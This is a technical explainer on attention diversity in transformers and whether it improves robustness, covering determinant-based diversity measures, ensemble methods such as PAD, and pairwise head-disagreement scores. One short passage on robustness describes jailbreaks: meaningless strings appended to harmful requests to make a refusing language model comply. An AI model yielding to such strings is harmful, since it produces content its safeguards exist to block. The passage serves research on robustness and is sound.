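# Attention diversity and the robustness of transformer models: how it is measured and what the evidence shows

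## Attention maps, heads and the meanings of robustness

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in a text model, small square patches in an image model) into a prediction. It does this largely through attention, an operation that updates each token with information from the others. A transformer runs many attention computations in parallel, and each produces an attention map, which is a table of weights that set how much information each token receives from every other token. A recurring idea in machine learning is that misleading input is less likely to cause errors in a model whose maps differ from one another than in one whose maps are nearly identical. Similarly, consulting several doctors helps less if they all rely on the same symptom, because that symptom could mislead all of them.

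Whether attention diversity makes a model more robust depends on what is diverse and on what the model has to withstand. Attention maps can differ between the parallel computations (heads) of one layer, between tokens, between layers, or between separate models whose answers are combined. A model may also hold up against a deliberate attacker and still fail on blurry photographs, or the reverse. An experiment on one kind of diversity and one kind of robustness is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

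### Self-attention, step by step

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. When all three come from the same sequence, the operation is self-attention. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, sets out the rest in three steps. With the scoring rule of Vaswani and colleagues filled in, they are:

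$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The score $e_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1. The last step multiplies the value vectors of all tokens by these weights and adds them up to give the attention output for token $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores moderate in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, long vectors would give very large scores and push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training.

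Take the sentence "The film was dull", and suppose that queries and keys have four entries, so that the divisor is 2. Say the query of "dull" has dot products of 0, 4, 2 and 2 with the keys of the four words in order. Halving gives scores of 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20. This row of weights is the attention vector of "dull". The same arithmetic with other invented scores fills in the remaining rows:

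| reading token | The | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| dull | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "film", (0, 1) for "dull" and zero for the other two, then the output for "dull" is (0.53, 0.20), which comes mostly from "film".

In this map every word attends to every other, as in most models that classify text or images. Models that generate text mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. With this mask, the row for "The" would be (1, 0, 0, 0) whatever the model had learned. Any measure of diversity has to account for the mask, because it alone makes early rows similar across maps.

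One such computation, with its own three matrices and its own map, is an attention head. A layer has several. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries where the full token vector had 512, so that eight small heads cost about as much as one large one. Their reason for splitting was that a single head has to average: one set of weights serves every purpose at once, and a token that needs its grammatical subject as well as the word just before it gets a mixture of the two. The layer joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection:

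$$\text{MultiHead} = [\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_h]\, W^O$$

A head's attention map sets how much it draws on each token, while its value matrix and the output projection determine what it passes on. Two heads with identical maps can therefore pass on different information, since each has its own value matrix. Two heads with quite different maps can pass on the same information if the tokens they attend to carry similar values. The output projection can also shrink a head's contribution to almost nothing. Map diversity thus describes how heads differ in where they attend, which may not match how they differ in what they contribute.

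*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention maps of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, into four visible types. A sink head puts nearly all its weight on the marker at the start of the text. In a diagonal head, each token attends mostly to itself or its close neighbours. A uniform head spreads its weights evenly, and the fourth type shows no recognisable visual pattern.

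Some current language models lack a full set of attention maps to compare. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs up to September 2026 and describes several departures from the standard attention layer. Some models share keys and values between heads, but each head still has its own map because the queries differ. Sparse attention restricts each token to a chosen subset of the others, so most of the map is empty. Linear attention and state space layers compress the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size, so they have no softmax map to inspect. Many recent models mix these types from layer to layer. Most research on attention diversity concerns the standard layer, and its measures apply to a mixed model only in the layers that compute a map.

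### Four places where diversity can lie

*Between the heads of a layer.* Here one compares what different heads do on the same input. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) uses image collages that show a handwritten digit together with a car or a truck. The label depends on the vehicle, but in the training data the digit nearly always agrees with it. In a layer with diverse heads, some might respond to the digit and others to the vehicle. The training method rewards this separation through the heads' gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction depends on each part of the input by way of each head. It does not act on the attention maps themselves, so head diversity in this sense is only indirectly related to map diversity.

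*Between the tokens' vectors in one map.* This comparison is between the rows of one map, which comes from a single head or the average of several. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, draw an image model's map as a grid of 196 by 196 cells and look for vertical stripes. A stripe means that nearly all tokens attend to the same token. The toy map above has one under "film", where three of the four rows put more than half of their weight. Guo and colleagues call this pattern token overfocusing, but Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, points out that the term covers two properties: cross-row redundancy, which is how alike the rows are, and sharpness, which is how concentrated a single row is. In the toy map all four rows are equally sharp, because each contains the same four numbers in some order. Reordering the numbers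 so that every row peaked on a different word would reduce the redundancy without changing the sharpness.

*Between layers.* A transformer's attention maps can be similar from one layer to the next. *DeepViT* (2021) uses the term "attention collapse" to describe image models whose deeper layers compute nearly the same map. Heads have no natural order, so head 3 of one layer has no special relation to head 3 of the next, and comparing heads by number can miss a close match elsewhere. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) therefore pairs each head with the most similar head in the other layer before scoring them.

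Diversity can mean differences between the sub-models of an ensemble, a set of models that all receive the same input and whose answers a fixed rule combines into one. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that the usual practice of strengthening each network separately and then averaging the outputs ignores how the networks interact. They train the networks together and reward differences between them. These differences are between whole networks, which need not contain any attention. In other ensembles, the members are versions of one transformer that share most of their weights and differ in a few attention layers, so an input that disrupts the shared part disrupts every member.

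None of the four implies another. Suppose that in every head of a four-head layer, each token attends only to itself. The rows of each map are then as different as they can be, but the heads are identical. Now suppose that all tokens attend only to "The" in head 1, only to "film" in head 2, and so on. The heads now differ completely, but the rows within each map are identical. A study that reports "more diverse attention" could be describing either layer.

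### How an ensemble reaches one answer

The two common rules are majority vote and averaging. In a majority vote, each member names a class and the class with the most votes wins. Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest mean. The two rules can give different results. If three members give the film review above "negative" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the vote is two to one for negative, but the mean is 0.40, so averaging gives positive.

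The rule an ensemble uses to combine its members' outputs affects how it can be attacked. An average changes smoothly with the input, so an attacker who knows all the members can follow its gradient directly. A vote stays constant until a member changes its prediction, and then it jumps. Because this gives no gradient to follow, the attacker usually targets the average as a substitute.

### Robustness to what?

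An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model err. For images, the attacker is usually allowed to add any pattern $\delta$ as long as no pixel changes by more than a limit $\epsilon$. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, set the limit at one grey level out of 255, which is too small to see. They compute the pattern with full knowledge of the model's structure and weights, which is called a white-box attack. The simplest form of this attack takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. The stronger form they use, projected gradient descent, takes eight small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. For text, attackers instead introduce typos or swap in synonyms, such as "tedious" for "dull", to try to change the model's prediction without changing the meaning.

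Corruption and other forms of distribution shift involve no attacker, only test data that differ from the training data. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. Other test sets use new pictures. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch has line drawings, and ImageNet-V2 has new images collected using the original method. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. Its creators called them "natural adversarial examples", but they count as distribution shift here because nobody altered them. Researchers usually report plain accuracy on such sets. Ponnock divides accuracy on the shifted data by accuracy on the ordinary data, so a model with 40% on the shifted data and 80% on the ordinary data scores 0.5. He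 calls this ratio effective robustness. Earlier work used that name for a different quantity, how far a model's accuracy exceeds what a fitted trend would predict.

Jailbreaks target language models that have learned to refuse certain requests. *ProTransformer* (2024) distinguishes them from classic text attacks, which use typos and synonyms, and from prompt attacks, which alter the instructions around an input. It uses "jailbreak" to mean a meaningless string of characters that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply, though the term more widely also covers readable tricks such as role-play. The model's reply has no correct class to be checked against, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is harmful.

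Finally, robustness can mean that a model stays accurate after losing some of its own parts. The experimenter keeps the input clean, removes a layer or a head after training, and measures the remaining accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues delete whole blocks, so the signal bypasses them through the network's skip connections. Nicolicioiu and colleagues multiply the output of chosen heads by zero and scale up the rest to compensate.

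### Scoring an attack

Studies of attacks often report two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, and for jailbreaks it is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. The two can rank models differently. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly without an attack and 45 under attack, while model B classifies 60 correctly without an attack and 40 under attack. A has the higher robust accuracy, but B has the lower attack success rate, a third compared with half, partly because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

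Either figure holds only for the attack that produced it. Every attack searches only part of the permitted changes, and a better search can only find more errors. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against a perfect attacker, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. This is why it is important to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and target it directly. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) instead tests its defence, which adds secret tokens to an image model's input, with attacks that don't take those tokens into account. The resulting scores apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defence, and don't show what would happen if the attacker learned the tokens. An attack on a diverse ensemble can likewise ignore part of the defence if it is built on one member and then applied to the rest. Such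 an attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, whereas an adaptive attack is built on all the members jointly.

### Why one kind of robustness does not bring another

A corruption benchmark measures average performance over a set of corruptions chosen in advance, while an adversarial test searches for the worst case near each input. A model can classify a photograph correctly under thousands of random noise patterns and still fail on one found by gradient search, because random noise almost never points in that direction. Conversely, a guarantee against changes of up to one grey level per pixel doesn't cover a pencil sketch, which differs from a photograph by far more than that nearly everywhere. Jailbreaks differ even more from these tests, because the attacker can rewrite the prompt at any length and wants a particular behaviour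 from the model, whereas a wrong label is enough for someone attacking a classifier.

Diversity may even make a model less robust to the loss of its parts. If all the heads in a layer are copies of one another, deleting one and rescaling the others changes nothing, but an attack that misleads one head misleads them all. If the heads specialise, an attacker may have to mislead several of them in different ways, but each deletion removes something that no other head supplies.

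## Measuring diversity with determinants and volumes

To test whether diverse attention makes a model robust, researchers need to measure how much a set of attention vectors differ. For two vectors, the angle between them is enough. Three or more vectors have several angles, so the determinant measure combines them into one score by computing the volume of a solid whose edges are the vectors. For vectors of fixed length, the volume is close to zero when they point in nearly the same direction and largest when they are at right angles.

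As an example, suppose three sub-models of an ensemble read "The film was dull" and produce these attention vectors for the token "dull":

| sub-model | The | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The first row comes from the toy map above, and the other two contain the same weights in a different order. Each sub-model gives more than half of its weight to a different word, so the three look quite diverse at a glance.

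### From angles to a volume

The first step is to divide each vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The softmax makes each vector's weights sum to 1, but the lengths can still differ. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) has length 1 and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has length 0.5. Without the division, a set of vectors could enclose more volume just because each vector was concentrated on few tokens.

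Next comes the Gram matrix $G$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of unit vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$. For unit vectors this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the diagonal entries are all 1. In the example, the unrounded weights give every pair a cosine of 0.69:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.69 & 0.69 \\ 0.69 & 1 & 0.69 \\ 0.69 & 0.69 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is the determinant of this matrix, which is 0.23 here. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. The rhombus with these vectors as sides has area $\sin\theta$, so the determinant is the square of that area.

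For more vectors, *Script* (2025), which describes a way to discard redundant tokens in models that process images and text, proves the same relation in a few lines. Put the unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and factor it as $V = QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

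$$\det G = \det(V^\top V) = \det(R^\top Q^\top Q R) = \det(R^\top R) = (\det R)^2.$$

The determinant of $R$ is the product of its diagonal entries. The absolute value of each entry is the height of one vector above the space that the earlier vectors span. Multiplying these heights gives the volume, which extends "base times height" to any number of dimensions. In the example, the heights are 1, 0.72 and 0.66, so the volume is 0.48 and the squared volume is 0.23.

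No height can exceed 1, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the vectors are all orthogonal to each other. It is 0 when the vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one lies in the span of the others.

### How the score responds to similarity

When all $M$ vectors have the same pairwise cosine $c$, the determinant has a simple form. The Gram matrix stretches the direction (1, 1, …, 1) by a factor of $1 + (M-1)c$ and each of the $M-1$ directions at right angles to it by $1-c$. The determinant is the product of these factors:

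$$\det G = (1-c)^{M-1}\,\bigl(1 + (M-1)c\bigr)$$

| number of vectors | cosine of every pair | determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

Determinants from sets of different sizes are not comparable, because twelve vectors give a far smaller determinant than three with the same pairwise similarity. Taking the $M$-th root only partly corrects this, giving 0.79 for the three vectors and 0.62 for the twelve.

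*Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) describes a related problem with scale. Multiplying a matrix of similarities between $N$ items by a constant $k$ shifts its log determinant by $N \log k$, even though the items are the same. The paper proposes measuring the average shortfall per item against a maximally diverse reference set. Scaling attention vectors to unit length also addresses the effect of scale, but the result still depends on the number of vectors.

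The determinant can also distinguish sets that have the same average similarity. If two vectors are identical and a third is orthogonal to both, the pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3. The determinant is 0, as it is for any set with a duplicate, however different the other vectors are. Three vectors with a cosine of 1/3 between every pair have the same mean but a determinant of 0.74.

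A set of attention vectors can score 0 even if it contains no duplicates. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are all different, but the third is the average of the other two, so it lies in the plane they span and the three enclose no volume. Whether 0 is the right score for such a set depends on the purpose. A sub-model that divides its attention between two words could still give the right answer when an attack on one of them misleads another sub-model.

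### From random subsets to ensembles

Machine learning's use of determinants to express diversity owes much to determinantal point processes. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) introduced them to a wide audience in the field. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a fixed collection, in which including one item makes similar items less likely to be included. These distributions originated in quantum physics and random matrix theory, where they describe particles that repel one another. A search engine could use one to return pages on several meanings of an ambiguous query, where ranking by popularity alone might fill the list with a single meaning.

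*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives the formula for drawing a fixed number $s$ of items. If $M$ is the matrix of similarities between all items, and $M_J$ is the part of it that concerns subset $J$, then

$$P(J) = \frac{\det M_J}{\sum_{|K|=s} \det M_K}$$

When the similarities are inner products, the chance of drawing a subset is proportional to the squared volume its vectors span. Suppose one draws two of three unit vectors, where A and B have a cosine of 0.9 and both are orthogonal to C. The determinant is 0.19 for A and B and 1 for each of the other pairs. Dividing by the total of 2.19 gives A and B a probability of about 9% and each of the other pairs about 46%.

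The vectors in a determinantal point process can vary in length. If length represents an item's quality, a subset is more likely when its items are good as well as different. *In Conclusion Not Repetition* (2019), an early application to attention, used this approach in a convolutional network that summarises articles. It treats a high attention weight as quality, so the process favours parts of the article that are both highly weighted and unlike one another.

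Pang and colleagues took the determinant from this theory and put it to a different use. A determinantal point process selects from items that already exist, whereas their method makes the determinant a training reward, so that the vectors themselves change to raise it. Each of the $K$ networks in their ensemble outputs a vector $F^k$ of probabilities for $C$ classes. They delete the entry for the correct class $y$, scale the remaining $C-1$ entries to unit length, and set the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}_{\setminus y}$. The diversity of the ensemble on that input is

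$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\bigl(\tilde{M}_{\setminus y}^\top \tilde{M}_{\setminus y}\bigr).$$

Pang and colleagues delete the correct class because rewarding disagreement about it would reduce accuracy. With ten classes, three networks could all give "dog" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a dog. If the first divides the remaining 0.3 between car, frog and ship, the second between plane, truck and cat, and the third between bird, deer and horse, the diversity is 1 although all three are right. They hoped that an attack that pushed one network towards "frog" would then be less likely to push the others the same way.

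They also considered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. They rejected it because rewarding it during training can outweigh the loss for wrong answers, so a network can make errors while its total loss stays low.

### The PAD formula

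*PAD* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same determinant to attention vectors. PAD, short for "promoting attention diversity", is an efficient way to build an ensemble of text classifiers. All sub-models share one trained base model with fixed weights, and each adds its own small changes to the queries and keys of the first attention layer. Yang and colleagues report higher robust accuracy under several kinds of text attack.

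Let $A^m_h$ be the attention map of head $h$ in sub-model $m$, a table of $L$ rows and $L$ columns for a text of $L$ tokens. PAD first adds up the maps of all $H$ heads in that sub-model:

$$\hat{A}^m = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^m_h$$

It then scales each row $\hat{a}^m_l$ of the summed map to unit length:

$$\tilde{a}^m_l = \frac{\hat{a}^m_l}{\lVert \hat{a}^m_l \rVert_2}$$

For each token position $l$, PAD stacks the scaled rows of the $M$ sub-models into a matrix $D_l$ with $M$ rows and $L$ columns. The determinant of $D_l D_l^\top$ is the diversity at that position, and the average over all positions is the diversity for the text:

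$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \det\bigl(D_l D_l^\top\bigr)$$

Training minimises the average classification loss of the sub-models minus $\lambda$ times this diversity. Yang and colleagues use three sub-models and set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Since the diversity lies between 0 and 1, it can lower the total loss by at most 0.1.

The vectors in $D_l$ belong to different sub-models, so PAD measures diversity across an ensemble's sub-models. It does not compare the heads within a layer. Suppose that, for every query token, all heads of sub-model 1 attend only to "film", all heads of sub-model 2 only to "was", and all heads of sub-model 3 only to "dull". PAD's score is then 1, although the heads within each sub-model are identical. The rows within each map are also identical, which is the greatest possible cross-row redundancy.

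Adding up the maps can also hide real differences. For example, two sub-models might have two heads each. In sub-model 1, head 1 attends only to "film" and head 2 only to "dull", and in sub-model 2 the two heads swap roles. The summed maps are the same, so the score is 0. This may be sensible if the heads do interchangeable work, but each head has its own value matrix, so the swap can change the layer's output.

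### Features of attention that distort the score

Attention weights are never negative, so two attention vectors are orthogonal only if no token receives weight from both. A score of 1 therefore requires the sub-models to attend to non-overlapping sets of tokens. The softmax gives every unmasked token some weight, so a trained model can approach 1 but never reach it. A very high score may also be undesirable. In "The film was dull", only "dull" expresses the opinion, and with a score of 1, at most one sub-model could attend to that word in any given row.

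A short text can make the score 0 regardless of what the sub-models have learned. Attention vectors over $L$ tokens have $L$ dimensions, so any set of more than $L$ of them is linearly dependent and scores 0. For PAD's three sub-models, this matters only in texts of one or two tokens. In a model that masks later positions, however, the first token's row has only one nonzero weight and the second token's row has two. With three sub-models, both positions would score 0 in every text.

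Sharpness also affects the score. The attention vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.92 and a determinant of 0.15. If the weights sharpen to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the determinant rises to 0.95, although each sub-model still gives the most weight to the same token. Scaling to unit length does not prevent this, because sharpening changes the angle between the vectors as well as their lengths. In the example with three sub-models, doubling all the attention scores raises the determinant from 0.23 to 0.81 without changing the order of the words in each row. Training can therefore raise the score by making queries or keys longer, without sending attention to any new word. To show that diversity improves robustness, a researcher would need to rule out sharpness as the cause.

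Tokens that attract attention in every sub-model lower the score. Suppose that each of three sub-models has 12 heads. Six put all their weight on the marker at the start of the text, and the other six put all theirs on a word that no other sub-model attends to. The summed rows are then (6, 6, 0, 0), (6, 0, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 0, 6), with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair and a determinant of 0.5. The shared marker halves the score, which would be 1 if only the heads that attend to words were counted.

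A similar problem arises in *D5P4* (2026), which uses a determinantal point process to choose diverse candidates while a language model generates several texts in parallel. All the candidates contain markers for the beginning and end of the text, which make the vectors representing them more similar than their wording. To analyse how this shared component affects the log determinant, *D5P4* separates it from the remaining similarity.

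### The determinant and its logarithm in training

PAD rewards the determinant, and Pang and colleagues reward its logarithm. The two rewards rank any two sets of vectors in the same order, but they produce very different gradients during training.

A training step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model lowers the loss fastest. The determinant is a smooth function of the vectors and can never be negative. Wherever it equals 0 it is therefore at its minimum, and at the minimum of a smooth function the gradient is zero. If two sub-models have identical attention vectors, a reward for the determinant gives them no push apart. The same holds for any other linear dependence. Near such a point the push exists but is weak, as the next table shows for three vectors with the same angle between every pair:

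| angle | determinant | gain in determinant per extra degree | gain in log determinant per extra degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 0.80 |
| 10° | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.40 |
| 30° | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.05 |

For three unit vectors with the same angle between each pair, the determinant rises more than 600 times as fast with angle at 60° as at 5°. Maximizing the logarithm of the determinant instead pushes the vectors apart most strongly when they are nearly the same. For two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $\sin^2\theta$, and its slope, $2\sin\theta\cos\theta$, shrinks to 0 as the vectors meet. The slope of the logarithm is $2\cos\theta/\sin\theta$, which grows without limit as they meet.

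This matters for PAD because Yang and colleagues introduced the diversity term to keep sub-models from becoming alike during training. The sub-models can start with different added weights, so the gradient may not be zero at the start. But if the classification loss draws their attention vectors close together, the determinant does the least to push them apart when they most need separating.

The logarithm also has drawbacks. It is minus infinity when the vectors are linearly dependent, so a single duplicate can make the loss and its gradient unusable unless the programmer adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. It also makes an average over token positions more sensitive to low scores. In PAD, a position that scores 0 lowers the average only by its share, and high scores elsewhere can make up for it. If PAD averaged logarithms, one position with nearly identical vectors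 could dominate the average for the whole text.

When the vectors are already almost orthogonal, the logarithm comes close to a much simpler measure. Expanding it for small cosines $c_{ij}$ gives

$$\log\det G \approx -\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}^2,$$

so the log determinant is roughly minus the sum of the squared cosines. Attention vectors seldom come this close to orthogonal, since they have no negative entries and often share some tokens. For $M$ vectors that all have a common component, which by itself gives each pair a cosine of $\rho$, *D5P4* derives a different leading term:

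$$\log\det G \approx \log\det B - w\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}, \qquad w = \frac{2\rho}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Here $B$ is the Gram matrix that the common component alone would produce, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between vectors $i$ and $j$ after that component is removed. The log determinant now falls in proportion to the remaining similarity rather than to its square. For example, with three vectors and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor $w$ is 0.5.

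Pang and colleagues found that their log determinant cannot do its work alone. They add an entropy term, which rewards an average prediction $\mathcal{F}$ that spreads some probability over several classes, so that their full reward for one input is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log(\mathrm{ED}).$$

They prove that if $\alpha$ is 0, the best solution for any $\beta$ is for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, the same as without a diversity reward. The proof assumes networks flexible enough to produce any prediction. It relies on the scaling to unit length, which removes all information about how much probability the wrong classes receive. Three networks that each give "dog" a probability of 0.999 still have a diversity of 1 if each puts its remaining 0.001 on a different wrong class. The classification loss can therefore shrink the wrong probabilities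 towards 0 while the diversity stays at 1, and the networks end up with identical predictions.

The entropy term keeps a noticeable amount of probability on the wrong classes. With this term alone, Pang and colleagues show that the best probability $\mathcal{F}_y$ for the correct class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{F}_y} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{\mathcal{F}_y\,(C-1)}{1-\mathcal{F}_y}.$$

For three networks, ten classes and the value $\alpha = 2$ used in the experiments, the solution is a probability of about 0.59 for the correct class. Adding the log determinant then fixes how each network distributes the other 0.41. At the optimum, the networks divide the nine wrong classes into three groups of three, and each network gives about 0.14 to every class in its own group and nothing to the other six wrong classes. In the experiments, the entropy term alone produced far more diversity than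 ordinary training, so a high determinant in such an ensemble isn't necessarily due to the determinant term.

PAD has no entropy term, and the theorem does not imply that it needs one. Its vectors contain every attention weight, and the weights of each head sum to 1, so training cannot make the diverse part negligible, as it can with the probabilities of wrong classes. Training could still raise the score without adding much useful diversity, because PAD's average gives the row for a comma as much influence as the row for "dull".

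The calculation is fast for a small ensemble. The time needed to compute a determinant and the inverse matrix used in the gradient of its logarithm grows with the cube of the number of vectors. Pang and colleagues found that their method increased training time by about 10%.

### Applying the measure to heads

One could also build the Gram matrix from the attention vectors of a layer's heads instead of those of the sub-models. A short literature search in October 2026 found no published measure that uses the determinant or log determinant of such a matrix. The examples above suggest some reasons. Twelve heads with a moderate cosine of 0.5 between every pair score only 0.003, and the score falls to 0 if two heads have the same attention vector or the text has fewer tokens than the layer has heads.

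Several studies compute similarities between heads but summarise them without using a determinant or volume. *CARE* (2026), a method for telling apart visually similar categories such as bird species, adds the average cosine between the attention maps of different heads to its training loss. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) looks at the most similar pair of heads in time-series models. In one of these models, a penalty on high cosines made the heads more diverse but lowered accuracy on a dataset of recorded gestures from 92.05% to 87.50%.

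Other methods measure how far the whole matrix of pairwise similarities is from the identity matrix, which is the Gram matrix of orthogonal unit vectors. *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) does this with correlations between heads in a speech recogniser. *Self-attention Multi-view Representation Learning with Diversity-promoting Complementarity* (2022) penalises the squared difference $\lVert AA^\top - I\rVert_F^2$, where each row of $A$ is one of several attention vectors over the same input. Each row sums to 1, but its squared length, which is its diagonal entry in $AA^\top$, equals 1 only when the row puts all its weight on one item. The penalty therefore directly encourages sharp attention as well as differences between the rows.

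*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) forms a Gram matrix across heads from their query and key weights and reports its effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the heads occupy. Effective rank is much less sensitive to redundant heads than a determinant is. In a layer of 18 orthogonal heads, replacing one head with a copy of another would cut the determinant from 1 to 0, while the effective rank of the same Gram matrix would fall only from 18 to between 16 and 17 on the usual definitions.

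Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, also works from weights. His Head Diversity Index compares the key matrices $W_K^h$ of every pair of heads:

$$\mathrm{HDI} = 1 - \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\left\lVert \frac{(W_K^h)^\top W_K^{h'}}{d_k} \right\rVert_F^2$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the index is 1 when the key matrices of every pair are orthogonal. The index depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the singular values of these products, which Fokoué interprets as angles between heads, depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Changing the coordinates inside a head, and adjusting its queries to match, can change the singular values without changing its attention map. Converting each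 key matrix to orthonormal columns first would remove the problem. A determinant computed from the attention vectors would not have the problem, because the change of coordinates does not affect those vectors.

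## Other measures of attention diversity and where they disagree

Most studies of attention diversity use simpler measures than a determinant. They compare vectors two at a time and average the results, or they score each vector on its own. These scores take little compute and are easy to interpret, but two of them can rank models differently because they may measure different things, such as where heads attend, what heads pass on, or how similar the rows of a single attention map are.

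### Disagreement between heads

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, trained translation models with a diversity penalty and tried it on three parts of the attention layer. If head $i$ has value vectors $V^i$, attention map $A^i$ and output $O^i$, their scores are:

$$D_{\text{value}} = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(V^i, V^j), \qquad D_{\text{position}} = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{s,t} A^i_{st}\,A^j_{st}$$

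Here $i$ and $j$ each run over all $H$ heads. The score for outputs is the same as the one for values, with $O$ in place of $V$. The position score multiplies two maps cell by cell, with $s$ and $t$ running over their rows and columns, and adds up the results. Li and colleagues report $\exp(D)$, which is at most 1 and rises with disagreement. For a model with eight heads per layer, translating from Chinese to English, they found:

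| penalty in training | values | positions | outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| on values | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| on positions | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| on outputs | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

The penalty that pushed the heads' outputs apart did not change how much their attended positions differed. The penalty on positions likewise had almost no effect on how much the outputs differed. All three penalties improved translation. The penalty on outputs raised BLEU, a standard translation score, from 24.13 to 24.78, and the penalty on positions raised it to 24.42.

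Li and colleagues took the 0.007 to mean that almost all heads attend to the same positions, but heads that never overlap can get the same score. This is because the formula adds up products over the whole map without dividing by the length of the sentence, and it also compares each head with itself. Suppose eight heads read a 40-word sentence, and for every word each head puts all its weight on a different word from the other seven. Each head's comparison with itself contributes 40 and every other comparison contributes 0, so the average over the 64 pairs is 5, and $\exp(-5)$ is 0.007. If instead all eight heads spread their attention evenly, their maps are identical, yet the score is $\exp(-1)$, or 0.37, which is higher than the 0.219 that the position penalty achieved. The measure therefore responds to how evenly heads spread their attention at least as much as to how much they differ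 from each other.

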